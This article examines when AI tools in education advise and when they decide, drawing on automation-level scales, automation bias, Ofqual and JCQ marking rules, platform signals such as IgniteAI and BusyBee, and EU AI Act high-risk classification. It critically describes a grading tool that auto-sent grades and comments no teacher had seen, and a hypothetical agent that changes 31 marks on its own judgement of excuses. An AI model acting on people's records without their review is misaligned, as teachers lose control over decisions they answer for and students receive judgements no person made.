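# Advisory and decision-making AI in education: where the line falls and how platforms signal it

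## What it means for an AI tool to advise or to decide

Schools and universities use artificial intelligence (AI) tools in many decisions about students. An advisory tool gives its output to a person who is responsible for the decision. For example, it might propose a grade, and a teacher would then set the final one. The output of a decision-making tool takes effect on someone without a person deciding first. Many products fall between the two, and a school can move a product from one side to the other by changing a setting.

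The decisions vary a good deal in importance. Tools grade essays and exams, rank applicants for admission, and place students in remedial classes or advanced streams. Other software flags suspected cheating or alerts staff that a student seems likely to fail or drop out. A mistaken alert may lead only to an unnecessary phone call from a tutor, while a wrong rejection or a false accusation can set a student back a year. The field's vocabulary is not much help in telling advice from decision. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026), a survey of research on AI in education, classifies automated grading as "instructional assistance", alongside systems that recommend when a teacher should step in, yet describes the grading systems as "automatically assigning grades". Whether such a system only assists depends on what happens to the grade before it enters the student's record.

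The purpose of the grade also matters. Summative assessment counts towards a final result, while formative assessment serves only to help the student improve, and the same software can be used for both. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 19 teachers in Washington state used the platform Colleague AI with their classes. Teachers could use it formatively, by letting students read the AI's feedback and resubmit their work, or summatively, by allowing only one submission. In both cases, teachers reviewed the AI's feedback and returned their own grades.

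### Four functions and ten levels

The standard vocabulary for sorting such cases comes from engineering psychology and predates AI grading. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a principled way to choose which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Software that grades an essay gathers information when it collects the text and the marking rubric, analyses it when it compares the two, selects a decision when it chooses a mark of 14 out of 20, and carries the decision out when it records the mark and releases it to the student.

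A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A dashboard that lists which students have stopped logging in automates data gathering and some of the analysis, but lets the tutor choose whom to call. Someone still had to set the threshold at which a name turns red, and a tutor who calls only the red names leaves part of that choice to the software.

For the degree of automation, Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had drawn up with William Verplank in the 1970s. In plain words it runs as follows:

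1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
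10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The word "advisory" fits levels 2 to 5 about equally well, and a seller using it loosely might apply it to level 6. But tools at these levels are quite different to work with. A level-2 tool for essays might list the marks that the rubric could support, with reasons for each, while a level-5 tool gives the teacher a single mark and a button to approve it.

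A low level does not guarantee a small effect either. Suppose a university receives 5,000 applications and uses a tool to narrow them to 500 for staff to read. This is level 3, below level 4, where a tool suggests a single option. But the tool has decided the outcome for the 4,500 applicants whose files no person opens.

Critics object that the scale has only one dimension, which implies that more automation always means less human control. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues had expected. The levels are still useful as descriptions but less useful for ranking risk.

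The OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021) applied the six levels of vehicle automation, which descend from the work of Parasuraman and his co-authors, to the running of a lesson. At level 0 the teacher controls everything, and at level 5 the technology does. A dashboard of right and wrong answers belongs to level 1, because the teacher keeps full control. Cognitive Tutor, a maths program that picks the problems and gives feedback on each step, belongs to level 3, where the technology runs a broad set of tasks and notifies the teacher when she needs to step in. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma et al., 2026) draws on the model to describe how control can drift from instructors when students learn in AI chats that instructors cannot easily observe. The model is less useful for grading, because a teacher can run the whole lesson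 herself while a number she never examined goes onto a student's report.

### One essay, five arrangements

In this example, a tool marks one essay 14 out of 20. The model, rubric and mark stay the same throughout, and only the surrounding software changes.

| Arrangement | Who acts | If the teacher does nothing | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool gives comments only and keeps its 14 hidden | The tool comments; the teacher sets the mark | The essay has no mark | The comments, and later the teacher's mark |
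| 2. The teacher marks first, then opens the tool's 14 | The teacher, who sets a mark and then keeps or changes it | No mark goes out | The teacher's final mark, usually with no trace of the 14 |
| 3. The 14 is already in the gradebook as a draft | The tool enters the number; the teacher confirms or edits it | The draft stays a draft | Nothing until the teacher confirms, then 14 or her edited mark |
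| 4. The software posts the 14 at midnight unless the teacher changes it | The tool, unless the teacher steps in first | The 14 counts | A mark at midnight, which looks the same whether or not she read the essay |
| 5. The software posts the 14 at once, and the student may appeal | The tool; a person only after an appeal | The 14 stands unless an appeal succeeds | A 14 straight away, and a way to contest it |

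For the mark, the comments-only arrangement is level 1 on the ten-level scale. It still has influence, because comments usually imply a mark. Students read them that way. In Tian and colleagues' pilot, one English teacher reported that her students were confused when warm feedback came with a low score, and asked her whether the grade was accurate. A teacher who reads "clear structure, thin evidence" before she reads the essay already has a rough idea of where to look and what to expect.

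The tool is at level 4 because it suggests one option, whether the teacher marks the work first or sees the 14 before she starts reading. The scale does not account for this order, which may matter more than the level.

The draft in the gradebook is level 5, and it contains an approval step, a point in the software where nothing takes effect until a person confirms it. The design of that step matters a great deal. One product may ask the teacher to confirm each grade with the essay open beside it, while another may offer a single button that confirms grades for the whole class. Parasuraman and his colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it. In this case, the teacher now checks grades instead of marking essays.

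Midnight posting (level 6) is the hard case. The teacher could have changed the mark, so a supplier can truthfully say that she had the final say. But if she was ill that evening, the 14 took effect without a person first deciding, and the software was a decision-making tool for that essay. If she read the essay, agreed with the 14 and left it alone, the software was advisory. The mark is unchanged in both cases, so the system can't distinguish them unless it logs what she opened.

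A tool that posts marks immediately is at level 7 of the ten-level scale, and it plainly decides. An appeal brings in a person only after the mark has taken effect, and only if the student notices the error and is willing to complain. The scale does not cover student appeals because it describes only the computer and its operator.

Immediate posting is still acceptable in some settings. IBM was supplying schools with test-scoring machines in the 1940s, and few people think a teacher must approve each mark on a multiple-choice quiz. The teacher made the decision when she wrote the answer key, and the machine applies that key. An essay has no such key, so a tool that gives one a 14 is doing something closer to judgement. The Washington teachers also had practical reasons to be wary of the scores. One found that the platform had scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on a 10-point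 assessment, although the same teacher thought the written feedback was fairly accurate.

### Reliance, automation bias and anchoring

Whether an AI tool advises or decides depends both on who takes the final action and on how the tool's output affects that person's judgement. Psychologists have several terms for this effect.

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the tool's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes this behaviour, which an observer can record, from trust, which is an attitude. A teacher may distrust a tool and still accept its marks because 120 essays are due back on Monday.

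Over-reliance means accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the two ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called them misuse and disuse. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes them by whether the person's first judgement was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the person then changed that judgement. Suppose the tool gives an essay 14 but it deserves 11. A teacher who first gave it 11 over-relies on the tool if she changes her mark to 14, and rightly relies on herself if she stays at 11. If the essay deserves 14 instead, changing her mark from 11 to 14 is correct reliance on the tool, and staying at 11 is under-reliance.

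Marks on a scale also allow a measure of degree, which researchers call weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final mark} - \text{first mark}}{\text{tool's mark} - \text{first mark}}$$

A teacher who first gives 10, sees the tool's mark of 14 and settles on 13 has a weight of advice of 3/4. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the tool, and 1 would mean that she adopted its mark.

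Both measures require the teacher's judgement from before she saw the tool's output, and of the five arrangements, only the one in which she marks first provides it. When she confirms a draft 14 in the gradebook, nobody can tell whether she would have given 14 anyway. Measuring over-reliance also requires a correct mark, and essays do not have one in the way that sums do. Even for mathematics exams, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) uses a human marker's score as the reference. If two experienced teachers would give an essay 12 and 15, accepting 14 is not clearly an error. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experimental papers and found that the concepts behind these measures are still fragmented. Novices took part in 20 of the 22, so the findings may not carry over to teachers working in their own subject.

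Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. A fuller definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, distinguishes two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when the teacher confirms a mark of 14 for an essay that misreads the poem. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a tutor who waits for the at-risk list may fail to notice a student who logs in every day but understands nothing. Approval steps do not prevent such omissions, because the tool has proposed nothing to approve.

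Strictly speaking, automation bias is a disposition and over-reliance is what happens in a given case, but experiments tend to infer the bias from the over-reliance. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that the most common measure of the bias was agreement with incorrect recommendations.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number on a later judgement, even when the person knows the number is doubtful. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to produce a number that plainly had no bearing on the United Nations. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked for an exact estimate. The typical estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped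 at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

Automation bias and anchoring call for different remedies. A teacher with automation bias stops checking because the tool seems competent, so evidence of its mistakes might make her check again. An anchored teacher reads the essay properly but starts from 14 and adjusts too little, and it is less clear that a warning about the tool's accuracy would help her.

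### Three tests for the line

People have mostly used one of three tests to separate advisory tools from decision-making tools, and the tests give different results for the draft mark in the gradebook.

Under the first test, a tool is advisory if nothing takes effect until a person confirms it. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* takes this view when it treats grading as decision support, in which the model proposes scores and the instructor remains responsible for the final grade. By this test, the draft 14 is advice, whether the teacher spends ten minutes on it or one second. The test is easy to apply because anyone can see whether the software has an approval step.

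A second test is how much the tool's output influences the outcome. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, takes a similar approach when it exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. If teachers at a school confirm 98 of every 100 draft marks unchanged, the tool looks much more like the one deciding the marks than the approval step suggests. The figure alone does not prove this, since teachers would also confirm most marks from a very good tool. Applying the test properly requires finding out what marks teachers would have given without the tool.

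The third test is whether the user can judge independently. To reach a mark of her own, a teacher needs the essay, the reasons behind the 14, enough knowledge of the subject and enough time. She often knows things that the software does not. *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing* (Stephens, 2026) quotes Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford University, who argues against leaving all the decisions to AI, partly because it lacks context about students. By this test, the draft 14 is advice for a teacher with ten essays and a free afternoon, but probably not for the same teacher using the same software with 150 essays and one hour.

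## The view that human approval makes a tool advisory, and how education platforms signal it

People who hold that human approval makes a tool advisory usually mean approval by a named teacher who has the authority to change the mark, looks at the student's work and answers for the result afterwards, not just a click. Under these conditions, they argue, the software is only advisory, however often the teacher agrees with it.

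Universities already treat the person who approves a grade as the one who awards it. A professor with 300 students may ask teaching assistants to mark the exam scripts first. She then reads the scripts with the assistants' marks beside them, changes a few marks and signs the list. The assistants heavily influence the results, but the professor is considered to have awarded the grades, because the university gave her that power and students take their complaints to her. If heavy influence does not make a teaching assistant the decision-maker, it is hard to see why it should make software one.

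The view has practical advantages too. A school can tell in advance whether it is following an approval rule, but it can measure a tool's influence only after teachers have used it for a while. The rule also gives the student someone to question. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, head of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, told MPs in January 2026 that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He added that appeals, in which a student can ask for a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

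One engineering teacher came to hold this view after building his own grading tool. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes how he returned from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. He built an assistant that graded designs, code and photos of physical work against his rubric. Its auto-return feature could draft a grade and a comment and send both to the student without another click from him. A student then came up to him, happy about an encouraging comment that had motivated him to redo an assignment, but Swanson had never seen the comment.

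The comment was accurate, but it troubled Swanson that the student had received a teacher's judgement when the teacher hadn't made one. In April 2026 he replaced auto-return and the automatic grading of late work with a review dashboard. The AI still drafts every grade and comment, but he now edits, overrides, rejects or returns them himself. This is one teacher's account of his own product, so it is weak evidence about how other teachers would use such a dashboard. It does show that the approval view need not depend on AI making mistakes, because even a grading tool that never erred would give the student a judgement that no teacher had made.

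Some universities have written the view into policy. Ithaca College's *Canvas and AI Guidelines* state that AI features should not replace a faculty member's judgement. The University of the Basque Country's *AI and high-risk uses* places accountability on the institution and the people responsible for the process, never on the tool. The university also asks staff whether the AI determines the final decision in practice. It counts "merely formal review" as a sign that it does, and in that case considers the decision automated de facto. A supporter of the approval view can therefore accept that some approvals are empty and still hold that a genuine approval leaves the decision with the person who gave it.

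### Ofqual's rule on AI as sole marker

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, has turned this view into a rule. In September 2023 it wrote to the 240 or so awarding organisations it oversees, which issue about 11 million certificates a year, to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons in a policy paper. Its rules require a human judgement in marking decisions, and AI marking could be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are decided. Better technology might resolve the concern about fairness, but sole marking by AI would still break the rules unless Ofqual changed them. The paper leaves some room for that, saying Ofqual would need more evidence to be assured that sole marking by AI is appropriate.

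The human judgement requirement rests on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation, cites this definition in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Software therefore cannot be an assessor. But the definition also covers someone who only reviews marking, and it does not specify how thorough the review must be.

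Following a government white paper, Ofqual uses the term "AI" only for systems that are adaptive and autonomous. This excludes computer-based marking that can only apply a scheme set by human experts. The same reasoning makes it acceptable for a machine to mark a multiple-choice quiz. Ofqual took a slightly softer line on remote invigilation, telling awarding organisations in December 2023 that relying on AI alone was "unlikely" to comply.

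The rule still stood in late 2026. In January of that year, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". According to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*, Bauckham told MPs that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, although it can help detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. Ofqual's working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* covers different models for bringing AI into marking. On 16 July 2026, Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy paper with a new version that gives more space to innovation and growth. Ofqual said its regulatory approach "remains the same" in the announcement, which is reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

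The trade association eAA responded to the July update by pointing out that human markers are also inconsistent, because they tire and their standards drift. It accepts human oversight as fundamental but does not want it to become a reason to avoid innovation.

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), a body of awarding organisations, gives schools their detailed instructions. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) lets schools decide whether teachers may use AI to help mark coursework. If they do, an assessor must still review all of each student's work and decide on a mark, whatever the tool produced, and remains responsible for that mark. This is the full form of the approval view, which requires the assessor to have authority over the mark, see the work and take responsibility. *Using AI with confidence*, from the awarding organisation NCFE, also tells assessors to review every submission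 in full, and acknowledges that this may reduce some of the time saved.

The JCQ permission caused a public row in November 2026. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's, a London girls' school that bans AI marking, called it absurd in a Mail on Sunday report, which the Indian daily Amar Ujala relayed in *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026). He objected that teachers may use any chatbot, that nobody has trained them to mark with one, and that there is no evidence that mainstream chatbots can mark. JCQ's text of April 2025 already allowed AI-assisted marking, though press coverage presented the guidance as new.

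JCQ and Ofqual defended themselves in slightly different words. According to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, a news aggregator's summary, JCQ said that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking, while Ofqual said that it cannot be the only marker. If a teacher sees the AI's mark, skims the coursework and changes one mark in fifty, the AI is not the only marker, but many people would call it the primary one. JCQ described its advice as consistent with Ofqual's position, but whether AI is the "primary" marker depends on how much it influenced the mark, which is irrelevant under a rule that requires only human approval.

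Ofqual's rule covers regulated qualifications, not weekly homework essays, university modules or schools in the United States. In those cases, the assurance that a tool only advises has to come from the institution's own policy and from the platform.

### What the platform calls its output

Platforms signal that a tool is advisory either by describing it that way or by preventing the software from doing something until a person acts. A description alone may have no effect. For example, a supplier could print the word "draft" above a mark that students can already see. It also matters who receives the signal, because the person who buys the software is rarely the person who grades with it.

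The simplest signal is the name a platform gives its AI's output. Canvas, Instructure's learning management system, has a set of AI features called IgniteAI. One produces "suggested scores" and feedback based on the rubric in SpeedGrader, where instructors grade, according to Ithaca College's *Canvas' IgniteAI Features and Nutrition Facts*. Another drafts a rubric, which the instructor edits before publishing, according to Montclair State University's *What IgniteAI features are available now in Canvas?*.

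"Suggestion" and "draft" are both modest words, but a suggestion stays separate from the work until someone adopts it, while a draft already has the form of the finished work and needs only to be confirmed. Other names give even less of a hint that the user might disagree. IgniteAI Insights for Discussions assesses students' work by scanning each reply and flagging how relevant and substantive it is, and the word "insight" could easily lead an instructor to treat that assessment as a finding.

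If the wording is on the grading screen, the teacher sees it at the right moment. But the wording only describes the tool, and experiments would be needed to show whether the choice of word changes what teachers do.

### AI Nutrition Facts

Instructure also publishes a specification sheet for each AI feature, modelled on the nutrition labels on packaged food. *AI Nutrition Facts*, a post on the company's community site by an employee with the username zachp, explains the sheet's twelve fields. The right-hand column of this table describes how much each field would help someone who wants to know who decides a grade.

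| Field | What it covers | Help in finding out who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Base Model | The model behind the feature and what it can do | Little; the same model could suggest marks or post them |
| Trained with User Data | Whether customer data trained the model | None |
| Data Shared with Model | Which customer data the model receives | Some; it may show whether the tool uses more than the essay |
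| Data Retention | How long data about the feature's use remains | Some; a school may need old data to examine a disputed mark |
| Data Logging | Whether logs show what the AI produced and how | Some; but a log of the AI's output need not show what the teacher read |
| Regions Supported | Where the tool may operate | None |
| PII | Whether the feature exposes personally identifiable information, and where | Little |
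| AI Settings Control | Whether settings govern the feature's availability and use | Some; it shows who can switch the feature on |
| Humans in the Loop | Whether a person can modify, verify and correct AI-driven decisions | The most, but with a large gap |
| Guardrails | Mechanisms that prevent bias and other bad outcomes | Some; a compulsory approval step could appear here |
| Expected Risks | Known risks of using the feature | Some; it may warn of unreliable scores |
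| Intended Outcomes | The purpose, such as personalised feedback | Little; a stated purpose does not limit use |

The weakness of the Humans in the Loop field is the word "can". The supplier of the tool that posts a 14 at midnight unless the teacher changes it could honestly answer yes, because a person can modify that mark. So could the supplier of a tool that posts the 14 at once, as long as somebody can correct it after an appeal. The post suggests that buyers ask whether there are tools to review, change or block the AI's output. That is a better question, but the supplier of the midnight tool could answer yes to it too. A field stating what happens if the teacher does nothing would distinguish these products. The description of Humans in the Loop also refers to "AI-driven decisions", which is odd for a grading feature that offers suggestions.

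AI Settings Control applies to the feature as a whole. The post lists questions for buyers about whether they can turn the feature on or off, who controls it, and for which users. A university can learn from the answers whether the choice belongs to its administrators or its lecturers, but not how a particular essay got its mark.

The sheet is written for buyers. The post invites them to check each tool against their organisation's criteria and to build the right platform for their institution. Ithaca College links to the sheets from a help page for faculty, students and staff, so a lecturer could read the one on grading. But if only an administrator has read it, the sheet doesn't help a lecturer who is grading 60 essays in SpeedGrader late at night. The sheet describes the product and constrains it only indirectly, when an institution reads it and decides not to enable the feature.

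### Switches and buttons

Some platforms and universities keep AI features off until an instructor turns them on. At Ithaca, the IT department first reviews each feature against criteria that include privacy, teaching value and environmental responsibility. Features that fail stay unavailable, while those that pass are off by default until a faculty member activates them for an individual course. Montclair's instructors have similar switches in their course settings, but inbox translation doesn't need to be turned on.

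An off switch can prevent a feature from influencing grades, but the instructor sees it when she sets up the course. If she turns on grading assistance in September, the switch plays no part in what she does with a suggested score in December. Turning it on shows only that she chose to have the tool, not that she judged the essay.

A button that the instructor sees while she works is a signal closer to the decision. According to Ithaca's help page, the instructor triggers grading assistance, discussion summaries and rubric generation. These user-initiated triggers constrain the software in one respect, since it produces output, such as a suggested score, only when someone asks for it. This matters somewhat on the approval view, because a teacher who asks for a second opinion seems to be in charge in a way that a teacher who finds one already in her gradebook may not be.

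But the button controls only when the advice arrives. She might press it before reading the essay or after deciding on her own mark, and experiments would have to show whether that order affects her judgement. Pressing the button also doesn't commit her to checking the score. To ensure she checks it, a platform needs a second control between the suggestion and the student.

### The approval step

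BusyBee, a grading assistant for schools made by Agilix Labs, has such a control. The software compares each submission with the teacher's rubric, then holds a suggested score and comment for the teacher to review. No grade reaches a student without "explicit teacher approval", according to Agilix Labs' press release *Teacher acceptance of AI-suggested grades has grown from 48% to 63%* (2026). This is the vendor's own claim, but a school administrator could test it by submitting an essay from a dummy student account, leaving the suggested score unapproved for a week and checking whether a grade arrives.

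If the claim is true, this is the strongest of the signals, because the teacher sees it every time she grades and it limits what the product does. It would have prevented the midnight 14. It also holds back the comment along with the score. A platform that held back only the scores could still have sent Swanson's student encouragement that Swanson never saw.

An approval step can't ensure that a teacher has properly reviewed the work. Swanson says teachers must check the work against the rubric, not just glance at a score and click approve. His dashboard lets him handle the drafts in one pass, and he still describes the process as fast. A backlog of 450 assignments would take seven and a half hours at one minute each and under 40 minutes at five seconds each, but the software would record 450 approvals either way. Agilix treats the growing share of suggestions that teachers approve without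 edits as a sign of trust, but a teacher can approve a suggestion unedited after reading it carefully or without reading it at all.

Designers could require more of the teacher by keeping the approve button inactive until she has opened the essay, or by preventing her from confirming a whole class at once. These measures would bring the product closer to JCQ's demand that a person review all the work. But they would take more of her time, and she could still open an essay without reading it.

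### Warnings about doubtful output

Tools that look for cheating need different signals because their output influences a teacher as soon as the teacher sees it, with no approval step like the one for grades. Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checking, has an AI writing indicator that shows the percentage of a submission its software classifies as AI-generated. Since 2024, the indicator has shown an asterisk instead of a number for results from 1 to 19 percent, a range in which Turnitin considers false positives more likely. Turnitin also warns that the indicator may be wrong and should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Instructors can see the indicator, but students ordinarily cannot.

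The asterisk limits what the product shows, and a teacher who never sees a score of 12 percent can't accuse a student over it. The warning is only text, and the indicator looks the same whether or not the teacher follows it, so the warning binds her only if her university adopts it as a rule.

Ofqual takes a similar position in its advice to awarding organisations. Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications* reports that detection tools may provide evidence in an investigation but should not decide the outcome alone, because they produce both false positives and false negatives. The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, is more sceptical. Its head of strategy said that AI detection software is not reliable enough to justify penalising students, according to World Journal's *英國管大學生AI作弊 規定校方新增現場口試*, a Chinese-language report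 from November 2026. He would prefer universities to design assessments that leave no opportunity to cheat.

The "not the sole basis" requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds, because the score can influence the other evidence. Suppose a tutor sees a score of 80 percent, rereads the essay and now finds the prose suspiciously smooth. She can cite both the score and her own reading, but if she would not have found the prose suspicious without the score, her reading is largely a product of it. An independent check would need evidence that the score could not have influenced, such as the student's earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay.

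### What the student is told

Most of these signals never reach the student. According to Ithaca College's help page, students can't see the grading tool in Canvas, but they are notified if the instructor used it. The college's guidelines recommend that faculty be open with students about using AI. The University of the Basque Country goes further for sensitive uses such as grading and admissions, expecting staff to tell those affected that AI is in use and for what purpose.

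A bare notice that the teacher used AI leaves out most of what a student would want to know. The same notice could describe a teacher who wrote her own comments and checked them against the tool's, or one who approved thirty scores in a minute. Swanson advises schools not to settle for "AI may be used". He would tell students that AI drafts the comments and grades, that the teacher reviews them, where their work goes, and whether anyone trains models on it. One of his administrators asked for the syllabus to include this information and for the teacher to regrade contested work by hand.

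Telling students about the AI may change what they do, though it doesn't restrict the software. Swanson found that students challenge the AI much sooner than they would challenge him. A few times the tool took off points for work it had missed, usually because of a cropped screenshot or pale handwriting, and he gave the points back when the students came to him. This supports the approval view, because the students could go to a person with the power to correct the grade. It also means that those errors had got past his review the first time.

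### When one request covers many records

All of these signals depend on a person deciding what to do with the tool's output. That is harder to assume with agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps in software by themselves after one instruction. Instructure now offers an agent for its products and promises on its *IgniteAI* page that it "doesn't just suggest or brainstorm. It takes action." On the same page, Instructure says that IgniteAI "always" keeps the user in the loop.

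Both statements could be true if the loop consists of one instruction at the start. Ithaca's help page describes the Instructure agent as a way for instructors and administrators to build content in a course, which need not affect anyone's grade. But a lecturer might ask an agent with access to the gradebook to remove the late penalty for everyone who had a good reason, and the agent might read 80 messages, accept 31 excuses and change 31 marks. The lecturer would have had the authority to make each change, and she would have to answer for them all without having looked at a single case.

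Whether she decided those marks depends on what she asked for. If she had told the agent to give everyone two more points because question 7 was faulty, the decision would have been hers and the agent would only have carried it out. But "a good reason" requires the agent to judge each excuse, and it may accept a funeral but not a broken laptop. An approval step would need to show her the 31 accepted excuses and the 49 rejected ones before any marks changed, and let her alter each decision. A single "Apply changes" button would technically meet the approval test, but it would let her approve all 80 decisions without seeing them.

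Ithaca has so far not made the IgniteAI agent available to instructors while its IT department studies the tool. Its guidelines forbid users to share their Canvas login with outside agents or browser add-ons, and make each user responsible for all actions under that login. A lecturer who broke the rule would be responsible for every change an agent made, including changes she had never seen.

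## The view that influence on the outcome is what counts: the EU AI Act

Some people judge a tool by how much it shapes the outcome, regardless of who approves the result. When a teacher confirms a 14 because it was already in the gradebook, the software has still determined the mark. If grading software is too harsh on students writing in a second language, they lose the same points whether it posts the marks directly or a teacher approves them unchanged. Someone who holds this view can accept that the professor with 300 exam scripts awards the grades and still want a check on how well her assistants mark.

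The EU AI Act comes closest to putting this view into law. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, which it defines by their intended use rather than by whether they advise or decide. Many of these systems only make recommendations. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, which uses it. For a grading tool, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is a school or university.

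### From the list to the filter

Providers must classify their own systems before selling them. The European Commission explains how in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The provider first checks whether its product is an AI system. The Act's definition covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A scanner that compares pencil marks with an answer key probably falls outside it.

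The next step is to look for the product's intended purpose in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Point 3 covers education at every level, from early childhood to adult courses, and lists four uses:

- (a) deciding who gets access or admission to an institution or programme, or assigning people to one;
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes, including when those outcomes steer a student's learning;
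- (c) assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access;
- (d) monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests.

A system on the list is high-risk unless it passes the filter in Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. To use the filter, the provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

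- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for. Scoring or ranking the applications would go too far.
- (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. It may flag contradictions in a finished document, for example, but may not supply a substantially different answer.
- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
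- (d) It performs a preparatory task before an assessment, such as indexing or translating documents.

A system that profiles people cannot use the filter, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement about them. But the Commission expects that education tools on the list will often profile students, so the filter leaves much less room for exemptions in education than the four conditions alone suggest.

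Profiling does not make an unlisted system high-risk under this rule. The Commission leaves out learning analytics platforms that track students' engagement and give teachers insights, although these seem to evaluate behaviour. The dashboard that turns absent students' names red would therefore probably be outside the rule.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission, the EU's executive body, published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives 23 June as the deadline for comments. The final guidelines had not appeared by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note on a website that publishes law firms' commentary. They will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

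Under the draft, a person's involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the system belongs on the list. It can matter at the filter stage, but only as evidence that the tool's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the tool improves finished work. A provider can't make a listed system low-risk just by requiring a person to take part. If a company sold a product like BusyBee in the EU for grading work that counts, the approval step would not keep it out of the high-risk category.

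The European Commission also reads "preparatory" narrowly. A tool counts as preparatory if it gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance before she decides on a benefit claim, because that is general information. If it makes a specific recommendation on the claim or evaluates it, it plays a decisive role and is no longer preparatory. In grading, a tool that finds the right page of the rubric would be preparatory, but one that suggests a mark would not.

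Providers can't avoid this by dividing a product into parts. A company might sell one module that extracts a student's answers, another that matches them to the rubric and a third that turns the matches into a mark. The extraction module looks procedural on its own, but the Commission would assess the modules together because their joint output materially influences a decision about a student. A component can keep its exemption only if it is separable and does not feed into such a decision.

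The same principle applies to agents, so one that opens exam scripts, drafts marks and enters them counts as a single system. The agent that waives late penalties for students with good excuses is harder to classify. It changes marks that count, but it judges the excuse, and point 3(b) is about the evaluation of learning.

Under the Act, a provider's description of its product matters more than the labels on a grading screen. The Act determines a system's intended purpose from its instructions, technical documentation and sales material together. If a company's terms of service exclude exam grading but its advertisements show a teacher grading exams with the product, the exclusion does not keep the system out of the high-risk category. A general-purpose chatbot can also qualify as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk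 uses.

The rule classifies systems by intended purpose, so it measures influence only indirectly. The provider has to classify a system before anyone uses it, when there are no figures on what users do with its output, so it looks at the task instead. A tool whose suggested marks teachers reject half the time is therefore high-risk, and so is one whose marks they confirm 98 times out of 100. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a note on hiring software, interprets the draft as making classification depend on a system's actual influence on decisions. That is a sound warning to employers who rely on a formal human sign-off, but it is not quite how the classification works.

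### The education examples, sorted by reason

*Education and vocational training*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help site, sorts the draft's examples into three groups: systems that are in scope and high-risk, systems that are out of scope because their use is not on the list, and systems whose use is on the list but which are exempt under the filter. The table groups the same examples by the reason that seems to determine each classification.

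| Deciding reason | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool evaluates a particular person for an institution or authority | Proposed grades on work that counts; end-of-unit reports that a teacher uses for final grades; recommendations to educators on course level; special education placement; eligibility for admission, scholarships or vocational courses; matching to apprenticeships | High-risk |
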